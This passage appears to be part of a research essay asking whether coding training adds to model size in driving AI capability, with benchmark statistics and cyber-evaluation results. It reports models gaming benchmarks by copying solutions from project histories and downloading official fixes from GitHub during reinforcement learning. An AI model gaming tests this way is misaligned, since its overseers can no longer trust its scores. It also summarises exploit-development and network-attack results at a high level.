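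The Qwen Team found a likely reason for such reversals. When it trained models on worked examples from one harness, the gains transferred only weakly to others. Coding models therefore specialise partly in a particular set of tools. OpenAI built GPT-5-Codex for its own Codex software, and Cursor trained Composer 2 in its own editor's harness. Tests in the developer's harness will tend to favour the coding model, and tests in other harnesses may miss some of what it learned.

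Coding models may also work longer on each task. During reinforcement learning, the average number of steps that Qwen's software engineering expert took rose from 50 to 130. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-Codex spends about twice as long as GPT-5 on the most demanding tenth of OpenAI employees' requests, and uses 93.7% fewer tokens on the simplest tenth. A general model given the same extra time might close part of the gap. None of these developers compares the coding and general versions of a model using equal computation per task.

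A small change in settings can affect a score more than the extra coding training did in the GPT-5.2 pair. OpenAI raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score on OSWorld-Verified from 64.7% to 74.0% by letting it see screenshots at their original resolution. GPT-5.2's published score on that test also rose, from 37.9% to 47.3%, between the two announcements.

Developers also decide which comparisons to publish. OpenAI left its general model out of one table, the Qwen Team left its own out of its agentic tests, and Cursor published no results outside coding. A developer selling a coding model has little reason to publish a test on which its general model does just as well. Published gaps between coding and general models are therefore more likely to be too large than too small.

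### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench

Many of these comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI has since rejected. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its tasks (27.6%), chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed those tasks and solved all the rest would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of that slowdown may reflect the benchmark's limits. OpenAI also found evidence that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

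OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and reported that the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after finding that about 30% of the tasks were faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

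A score of 80.3% is surprising if 30% of the tasks are faulty. Some faulty tasks may still be passable, and some passes may come from copying. A study by Cursor, described second-hand on a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026), supports the copying explanation. When Cursor blocked access to project histories and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score reportedly fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's newer model, Composer 2.5, also scored lower.

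Faulty tasks alone can't hide a large gap between a coding model and its general counterpart. If neither model can pass 30% of the tasks, a gap of 0.8 points on the whole test corresponds to about 1.1 points on the sound tasks. Copying is a bigger problem because coding training can teach it. The Qwen Team found that models learned during reinforcement learning to download the official fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub, even after the team had removed the obvious routes. The team blocked this behaviour and checked by hand that it had stopped. If a developer missed it, the coding model would score further ahead of its general counterpart without being better at programming.

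Faulty tasks could also hide an interaction between model size and specialisation, because they lower the highest achievable score. The strongest models score close together below that limit, so specialisation appears to add little to them. Cursor notes that Anthropic's low-cost Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, close to GPT-5's 74.9%, and considers this out of line with the two models' results on broader tests.

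### Coding lines and general models

In March 2026 OpenAI merged the capabilities of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex into GPT-5.4, which it offers both for general use and in Codex. OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 as the first of its main reasoning models to include those capabilities.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 55.6% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
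| OSWorld-Verified | 47.3% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 65.8% | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| GDPval (office work in 44 occupations) | 70.9% | 70.9% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.4% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

Specialisation may add so little that a separate model isn't worth keeping, which would fit the tiny gaps between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Alternatively, OpenAI's general models may now be coding specialists as well. GPT-5.4 keeps most of the 15-point gain on Terminal-Bench that GPT-5.3-Codex made over GPT-5.2, and it does much better at office work.

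The two readings are compatible, because a final round of coding training will add little to a general model that has already received most of that training. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had trained the reasoning model underlying GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on agentic tasks in software engineering, mathematics and research. Cursor likewise notes that the general models it could start from had already been trained on large amounts of code. The gap between a coding model and its general sibling then measures only the effect of the final round, and understates what coding training contributes in total.

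OpenAI has not explained how it combined the two lines. The Qwen Team's method of training one model to reproduce several experts shows that a developer can combine models with almost no loss of general knowledge. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the merger, to make choosing a model simpler for Codex users, so the decision is weak evidence about the value of specialisation.

If general models now include heavy coding training, the four-model comparison is harder to make, because it needs a large general model without that training and a developer may never release one. A model's label is also a poor guide to its training, so an unusually good coding score from a large "general" model could come from size, specialisation or both.

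Other developers still release separate coding models, partly because they can be cheaper to run. Qwen3-Coder-Next uses only 3 billion parameters for each token. Cursor found that Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, close to GPT-5.4's 63.9%, and that a typical task cost about as much as it did with smaller models or with larger models on low-effort settings.

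## Statistics over many models: is coding a separate ability?

Developers rarely publish matched pairs of coding and general models, but the scores of many unmatched models can also help show whether coding is a separate ability. If one general ability accounts for nearly all the differences between models, a model's other scores will closely predict its coding score, and specialisation will cause only a small departure from the prediction. If coding is separate, some models will be far better or worse at it than their other scores predict.

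The published analyses find a strong general factor and no separate coding factor. This finding is weaker evidence against the size and interaction claims than it seems, because a general factor can appear even when coding improves much faster than everything else.

### Principal component analysis

Researchers often use principal component analysis to look for a general factor. This method replaces a table of benchmark scores with a few weighted sums of those scores. The scores below are made up.

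| Model | Coding | Maths | Average | Coding minus maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 20 | +10 |
| B | 35 | 45 | 40 | −10 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 60 | −10 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 80 | +10 |

The first component is the weighted sum of the coding and maths scores that varies most between models, with the squared weights adding up to one. Here both weights are 0.71, so the component ranks models by their average score. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0.71 for coding and −0.71 for maths, so it measures how much better a model is at coding than at maths.

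The first component accounts for 95% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and the second for 5%. Models A and D are relatively strong at coding, but this shows up only in the second component.

Suppose that four models score 10, 30, 50 and 70 in coding, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 in maths. Each step up adds twice as many points in coding as in maths, but the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one component accounts for all the variance. The size claim could therefore be true even if there is only a single general factor. The interaction claim could be true too, if developers gave their larger models more coding training and coding scores kept rising in step with maths scores.

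### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many models had not taken every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from five similar cases. These estimates may strengthen the general factor a little, because they follow the pattern already in the data.

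The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, and the largest was 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Coding benchmarks had similar weights, at 0.29 for Aider polyglot, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.22 for GSO-Bench, which tests whether models can make software run faster. Models that did well at coding therefore tended to do well on the other benchmarks too.

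Epoch AI compared its results with those from random tables of the same shape, because even a table of random numbers has a largest component. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise. Epoch AI gives no percentage for the second component but lists its largest weights.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
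| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

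A model with a high score on this component is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its general level. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were from OpenAI, which is why Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Epoch AI takes this pattern as a sign of Anthropic's priorities, since the company has concentrated on agentic coding.

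However, Claudiness is not a coding factor, since none of its largest weights belongs to a standard coding benchmark. It also can't show whether specialisation matters more in stronger models, because the method makes it uncorrelated with the first component, the general factor. If the coding advantage rose steadily with general ability, that rise would be included in the first component.

Other analyses find a larger share for the general factor, depending on which models and benchmarks they include. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the general factor accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. The second component, which accounted for about 7%, contrasted HumanEval's Python exercises and grade-school mathematics with harder mathematics and science, so coding did not form its own group there either.

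On four benchmarks, the general factor's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. Krakauer links the fall to models trained to reason at length, which did especially well on hard problems. The fall could mean that abilities are becoming less correlated, but the later group contains only four models. Scores from four models yield at most three components, so the first accounts for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are.

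### Why release dates inflate correlations

A simpler check is whether coding benchmarks rank models differently from other benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 means the opposite order. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

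If the categories were separate abilities, the gap should be much wider. But the figures pool all the categories, so coding could be more separate than the average suggests. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common.

A bigger problem is that both figures depend on how far apart the models' release dates are. Suppose that developers release three models in each of four years, and that every model beats all those from earlier years at both coding and maths. Within each year, however, the models' ranking at maths is the reverse of their ranking at coding. The rank correlation is then −1 within every year but 0.89 across all 12 models, which makes coding and maths look like almost the same ability.

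Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks. To predict whether this year's best coding model will also be the best at cyber tasks, a forecaster needs correlations across models of similar age, which are probably lower than 0.68.

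### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes from the outset that each model has one general ability. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so a model with C equal to D should score 50%. The slope α sets how fast scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from published and in-house results, without using a model's size, training compute or release date. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

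WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, about 145, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Because of the different slopes, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The ECI can hide a model's strength in a single domain. If a model is unusually good at coding, its ECI falls somewhere between its coding level and its level elsewhere. The score depends on which benchmarks the model has been tested on, so a set made mostly of coding tests would give it a higher ECI. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain.

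If all strong models are unusually good at coding, the lead can disappear altogether, because the estimation gives coding benchmarks steeper slopes and the formula then predicts the high coding scores from general ability alone. Comparing the slopes of coding benchmarks with those of other benchmarks doesn't reliably recover the difference, because a benchmark's slope also depends on how varied its questions are. A test made of equally hard questions has a steep slope, since models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of ability.

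Epoch AI also publishes indices for software engineering (SWE-ECI) and mathematics (Math-ECI). For these, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in that domain (*Domain-specific ECI*). A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and an ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with an ECI of 160. The Cyber-ECI uses a variant of this method with extra cybersecurity benchmarks.

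These indices can show that one developer's models are unusually good at software, or that one model has jumped ahead in it. But Epoch AI's method makes every domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so we can't use the indices to tell whether software skills are improving faster than others in the long run, or to test the claim that larger models gain disproportionately at software.

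Anthropic's lead in software has lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, had a higher SWE-ECI than general ECI. Their Math-ECI was usually lower than their general ECI, though for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the two were within one point.

Epoch AI describes Claude's software lead over other developers' models only as consistent. If the specialisation effect grew with model size, that lead might be expected to widen as Claude models got larger. But it would also stay constant if other developers were adding coding training just as fast. Anthropic does not disclose its models' sizes, so nobody outside the company can match the lead to parameter counts.

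A 2026 extension of the index gives each model four abilities instead of one. Judging by the benchmarks that best define them, these appear to be fluid reasoning about abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic capability and performance on older question-answering tests. Coding is not a separate ability. SWE-bench Pro is one of the benchmarks that best define agentic capability, along with a test of remote freelance work. Software repair therefore seems to belong with other long tasks that use tools, which agrees with the pattern in the Claudiness weights.

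The four abilities predict left-out scores considerably better than a single one does, so the general factor fails to capture some real differences between test-takers. Part of the improvement probably comes from including humans, whose strengths differ greatly from those of the models. The data are also sparse, covering only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated fits produced the same four axes only with added assumptions, such as that newer models in a family usually improve on older ones. Fuller data could still reveal a separate coding axis.

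### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares domains on a scale that doesn't depend on other models. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore succeed at about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

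METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to nine existing benchmarks, including contest programming, mathematics, science questions and computer use. It also estimated a trend for Tesla's self-driving software.

| Domain | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Science questions, contest mathematics and contest programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
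| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

Software was "in the middle of the pack" among the intellectual domains. Its horizons were not clearly longer than those for mathematics or science, nor were they clearly growing faster. They were far longer than the horizons for computer use, which were about two years behind but growing at a similar rate.

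Differences in horizon length are hard to interpret because they depend on human speed as well as on the models. People can find and click a button in seconds, so a model that struggles to click buttons gets a very short horizon. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures on one of the computer-use benchmarks, according to its developers. Growth rates partly avoid this problem, since a constant difference in human speed cancels out.

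The estimates are rough, though. Many benchmarks had no measured human times, so METR estimated them from sources such as exam time limits. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed that task length affected success as much as it did in METR's own software tasks. That assumption made progress on LiveCodeBench look faster than it did when METR used the separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems.

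Some tasks don't suit the method. On one video benchmark, a model scored 81.7% on clips of under two minutes and 67.4% on clips of 30 to 60 minutes, so clip length was a weak measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether a model could do it.

The choice of domains matters even more for the claim about model size. METR notes that benchmark tasks are almost always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. This is true of coding, mathematics and science questions alike. The similar growth rates could therefore come from a general ability that improves everywhere, or from developers training hard on every subject a computer can mark. The growth rates also describe progress over time, which reflects much more than model size.

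### METR's measurements since then

METR has since extended its main series, but the series can't be used to compare coding with other subjects because its tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. After revising the tasks in January 2026, METR again found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 when it used its old estimates for the earliest models (METR, 2026).

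By spring, METR was running short of tasks hard enough to test the best models. METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one mistake had cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains METR's next set of measurements, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

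The November update also compared tasks that a computer can check with tasks that need judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the staff found none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar. On either account, models were weaker at this task than at checkable coding tasks.

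This contrast does not match the division between coding and other subjects. OpenAI also reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and more checkable. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

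People disagree about how to interpret that gap, partly because real tasks rely on background knowledge that a model may not have. If Naam is right, though, rapid progress in "coding" is partly progress on coding tasks that can be checked automatically. Reinforcement learning can reward success on those tasks, so models could improve more at them than at the rest of software work.

### When developers buy size and specialisation together

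Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own training, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world the general factor would mostly measure how much a developer had spent.

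Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks may be stronger evidence, although that training could still carry over to other subjects. A benchmark of a skill that no developer had trained for would be a better test. Scores that still followed the general factor would favour the deep world. Such a skill is hard to find, because outsiders rarely know what a model has been trained on.

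The same joint spending makes it hard to separate size from specialisation. Let S be the logarithm of a model's size and K the amount of coding training it received, and suppose that its coding score is

score = a + b × S + c × K + d × S × K

Here b is the effect of size, c the effect of specialisation and d the interaction between them. If every developer raises coding training in proportion to S, so that K = k × S, the formula becomes

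score = a + (b + c × k) × S + d × k × S²

The data now determine only the sum b + c × k. A large effect of size with no effect of specialisation fits exactly as well as the reverse, and adding more models that follow the same pattern doesn't separate the two effects. An interaction would make the scores curve upwards as size increases, but an S-shaped curve can produce the same bend without an interaction.

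Separating the effects of size and coding training requires models from developers who made different choices, such as a small model with heavy coding training or a large one with little. Anthropic's emphasis on coding provides some of this variation, but it can't be used to estimate d without the models' sizes. Epoch AI has little compute data for recent closed models and covers small models less completely than leading ones.

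Open-weight models with documented training are more useful. The formula that Hamidieh and colleagues fitted to 52 of them has no term for an interaction between the data mix and the number of parameters. Someone could add one, but developers who can afford larger models can usually also afford better data and more post-training, and the estimate of d would include the effects of those advantages.

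## Cybersecurity tests: do gains in coding carry over?

Forecasts that predict cyber capability from progress in coding assume that a model that gets better at coding also gets better at cybersecurity. The main evidence for this is Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than its predecessors at turning known flaws into working exploits. Its lead over them was probably larger in cybersecurity than in general ability. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better coding, reasoning and autonomy, while Beren suspects direct training on security tasks. Outsiders can't check either explanation.

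### Finding a flaw and making use of it

Suppose a library's lending program limits each reader to five books at a time. When a book is returned, the program subtracts one from the total for whoever's card is on the screen, without checking that this person had borrowed it. Noticing the missing check is vulnerability discovery, while working out a series of scans that lets a reader borrow six books at once is exploit development.

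Finding a software vulnerability and exploiting it both draw on coding skill. Finding one requires reading the program and spotting what its author took for granted. Exploiting it requires building something that works despite all the program's other checks, which usually takes many rounds of testing and revision, much like debugging. A model can still be good at one task and poor at the other. In March 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model at the time, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

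Other parts of security work depend less on code. Breaking into a company's network requires knowledge of how such networks are set up and a coherent plan spanning dozens of steps. Attackers also have to avoid detection, and defenders have to recognise signs of an intrusion among records of normal activity.

Cybersecurity skills don't always improve together. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing company Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on short exercises. Average success rose from 85% to 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion, the skill of avoiding detection.

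### Mythos Preview and exploit development

Two reports by Anthropic's security researchers compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the results on Firefox and on open-source projects. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the other two results, which use benchmarks that academic groups developed.

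| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source projects, crashes at the two mildest levels | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source projects, complete takeover of the program | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym, working exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, full control for 41 known flaws in a browser component | 0 | 21 |

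Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6, but the gap in finished exploits is many times larger. A modest improvement at each step could produce this pattern, because an exploit usually takes several steps and one failure can ruin it. If an exploit needs ten steps, a model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time finishes 0.6% of its exploits, while one that succeeds 90% of the time finishes 35%. The jump in finished exploits alone therefore doesn't show that Anthropic trained the model in some new way, or that size and specialisation reinforced each other.

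ExploitBench also records partial progress, and its results fit this explanation. Cheng and colleagues report that every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 got any further, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the component's main protective barrier.

Anthropic ran the Claude models in all of these tests. ExploitBench's academic authors checked the results and transcripts, and used the same harness (the software around the model) for all models. On ExploitGym, each model used the harness its developer recommends, so differences between companies' models there may come partly from the harness.

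### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one range, The Last Ones, taking over a simulated company network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and for a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its training.

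| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower (industrial control system) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Never completed |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Never completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never completed |

Counting only complete runs again exaggerates the difference between models. The early checkpoint completed all 32 steps in three runs and Opus 4.6 in none, but their averages were much closer, at 22 and 16 steps.

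Ten attempts per model is also a small sample. Even if the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, about a quarter of such comparisons would show a gap of at least three completions. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. The early checkpoint got stuck on the ordinary office-computer sections of that range, so its failure there was little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

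Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run real network because they have no active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### The Cyber-ECI

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into the Cyber-ECI to compare Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The Mythos Preview result is for the newer checkpoint, which Anthropic gave to its partners in April. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some early testers saw no difference between the two companies' models.

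Almost all of the benchmarks measure exploit development. Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code that still had room for improvement, so the seven-month lead doesn't cover that skill. The security company XBOW, however, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and judged it "extremely powerful for source code audits" but less powerful at validating exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*.

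The choice of benchmarks may somewhat exaggerate Mythos Preview's lead. Much of that lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money). ExploitGym and ExploitBench were new, and Anthropic had worked with their developers to test the model because older benchmarks were too easy for it. Measuring a strong model requires difficult tests, but if an index adds them just after one model arrives, part of the jump it shows may be progress that was already under way.

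Mythos Preview's SCONE-bench score also looks doubtful. Epoch AI describes a benchmark of 405 contracts and took most models' success rates from a chart covering all of them. It gave Mythos Preview 100% because Anthropic had written that the model exploited every vulnerability tested, but in Cheng and colleagues' report that remark refers to an updated version with only 12 contracts. The index therefore seems to compare scores from two different tests. Without that score the lead might be smaller, although the other three tests also show a large gain.

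### Did cyber improve more than general ability?

If Mythos Preview had been equally far ahead in everything, its general lead would be enough to explain its cyber results. According to Epoch AI, the highest general ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model seven months ahead in general ability would score about 8 points above that trend.

Analysts disagree about how far ahead Mythos Preview was. Anthropic (2026) calculated an internal version of the index for the system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of that part of the card, Anthropic fitted one straight line to scores before a chosen model and another to scores after it, and treated a steeper second line as a sign of acceleration. The internal scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.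 Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score uncertain.

Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's scale and concluded that the model broke only Anthropic's trend. In thezvi's summary of his argument, Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, but the field as a whole had not accelerated. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questions whether Naam's analysis is meaningful.

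If Naam is right, the model did gain disproportionately in cyber, because it was months ahead of every developer's trend in exploit development but close to the trend in general ability. If Anthropic's own index is a better guide, part of the cyber lead comes from a broad improvement. Even a disproportionate cyber gain would fit the transfer claim. Claude models have long been better at software than their general scores suggest, so if coding gains transfer, they should be similarly strong in cyber.

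### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities. This is a claim that coding gains carry over to cybersecurity, and it comes from the company that knows what the model was trained on. But Anthropic has not published the training tasks, and its statement could be true even if the model had practised a related skill, such as repairing insecure code, without being explicitly trained to write exploits.

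Beren, writing four days later and without inside information, drew the opposite conclusion from the pattern of scores. Cyber scores had risen enormously, software repair scores substantially and most others less. He also argued that security is almost ideal for reinforcement learning, because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one and there is a vast amount of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already had sealed-off test systems from its coding work, and Beren guesses that it could reuse the cyber tests from its safety assessments. This makes training on security tasks feasible, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic did it. The pattern of scores is also ambiguous, because a general improvement can greatly increase the number of exploits a model completes when each one requires a long chain of steps.

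Mowshowitz favoured model size as the explanation for Mythos Preview's general gains. Beren agrees that the model is probably very large, and guesses 10 to 20 trillion parameters, but he doesn't think its size explains the cyber results. The difference between the two checkpoints supports him. Checkpoints of one model normally have the same number of parameters, yet the newer one was well ahead of GPT-5.5 in exploit development and the early one was not. The later training must therefore have produced the extra lead. It could have included more coding practice, security tasks or an improvement in method, and the model's size may have helped it benefit from that training.

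The most direct way to tell whether coding practice or security tasks produced the cyber gain would be to train two copies of the same checkpoint. One would get reinforcement learning on coding tasks with everything related to security removed. The other would get the same amount of training with security tasks included. If the copy trained without security tasks showed most of the cyber gain, the transfer claim would be right. Repeating the experiment with a smaller model from the same family would complete the four-model comparison and show whether the carry-over grows with size. Only Anthropic could run this on Mythos Preview, but anyone with enough computing power could try it on open-weight models.

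Outsiders could make a rougher check by plotting each model's Cyber-ECI against its software score and fitting a line through every model except Mythos Preview. If cyber skill follows from coding skill, Mythos Preview should lie near that line. A position far above it would suggest training on security tasks. The check would fail if other developers had also trained their models on security tasks, because the line would then include the effect of that training.

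### Coding models and security variants

Comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.2-Codex, a version given extra coding training, is one way to test whether coding gains carry over to cybersecurity. The two models scored almost the same on OpenAI's cybersecurity exercises, but the extra training had barely raised coding scores either, so there was very little gain to carry over.

Scores rose far more on the capture-the-flag exercises that OpenAI uses to assess its models, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a test system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The later model was a coding model, but it was also built on a newer reasoning model whose training went beyond software, so the comparison can't isolate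 the contribution of coding.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 10 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on cyber tasks, a gain of about 0.5 in log-odds. The gain was about 1.1 for operating a desktop computer, 0.65 for command-line work, 0.3 for freelance programming jobs and almost nothing for the software changes in SWE-bench Pro. Cyber improved roughly in line with tasks that require a model to act on a computer for a long time, and much more than the repair of existing code. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that the "autonomy" in Anthropic's explanation may matter as much as the "code".

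OpenAI has since offered models specifically for security work. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* describes one that vetted companies can use for cyber tasks the ordinary model might refuse. Such a model can score higher on cybersecurity tests simply because it refuses less. A higher score is therefore poor evidence that security training added skill, unless the developer also publishes results for the ordinary model with its safeguards off.

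The same problem affects GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios reports that in third-party testing it was as strong as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits, while Epoch AI found the ordinary GPT-5.5 well behind on exploits. Security tuning might explain the difference, but so might fewer refusals or a comparison with the early Mythos checkpoint. The Decoder describes AISI's chart of range results as showing GPT-5.5-Cyber, but AISI's text refers to GPT-5.5, so the chart doesn't provide a side-by-side comparison either.

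Safeguards can also hide coding gains that did carry over to cybersecurity. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 except where Fable 5's safety filters are triggered, and there it scores about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who tested only Fable 5 would find that coding had improved but performance on blocked cyber tasks hadn't, and might wrongly conclude that coding gains don't carry over.

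### More tokens for the same model

A model's score on cybersecurity tests also depends on test-time compute, the computation it uses while working on a task. A model allowed to use more tokens can try more approaches, check its results and recover from mistakes, without further training.

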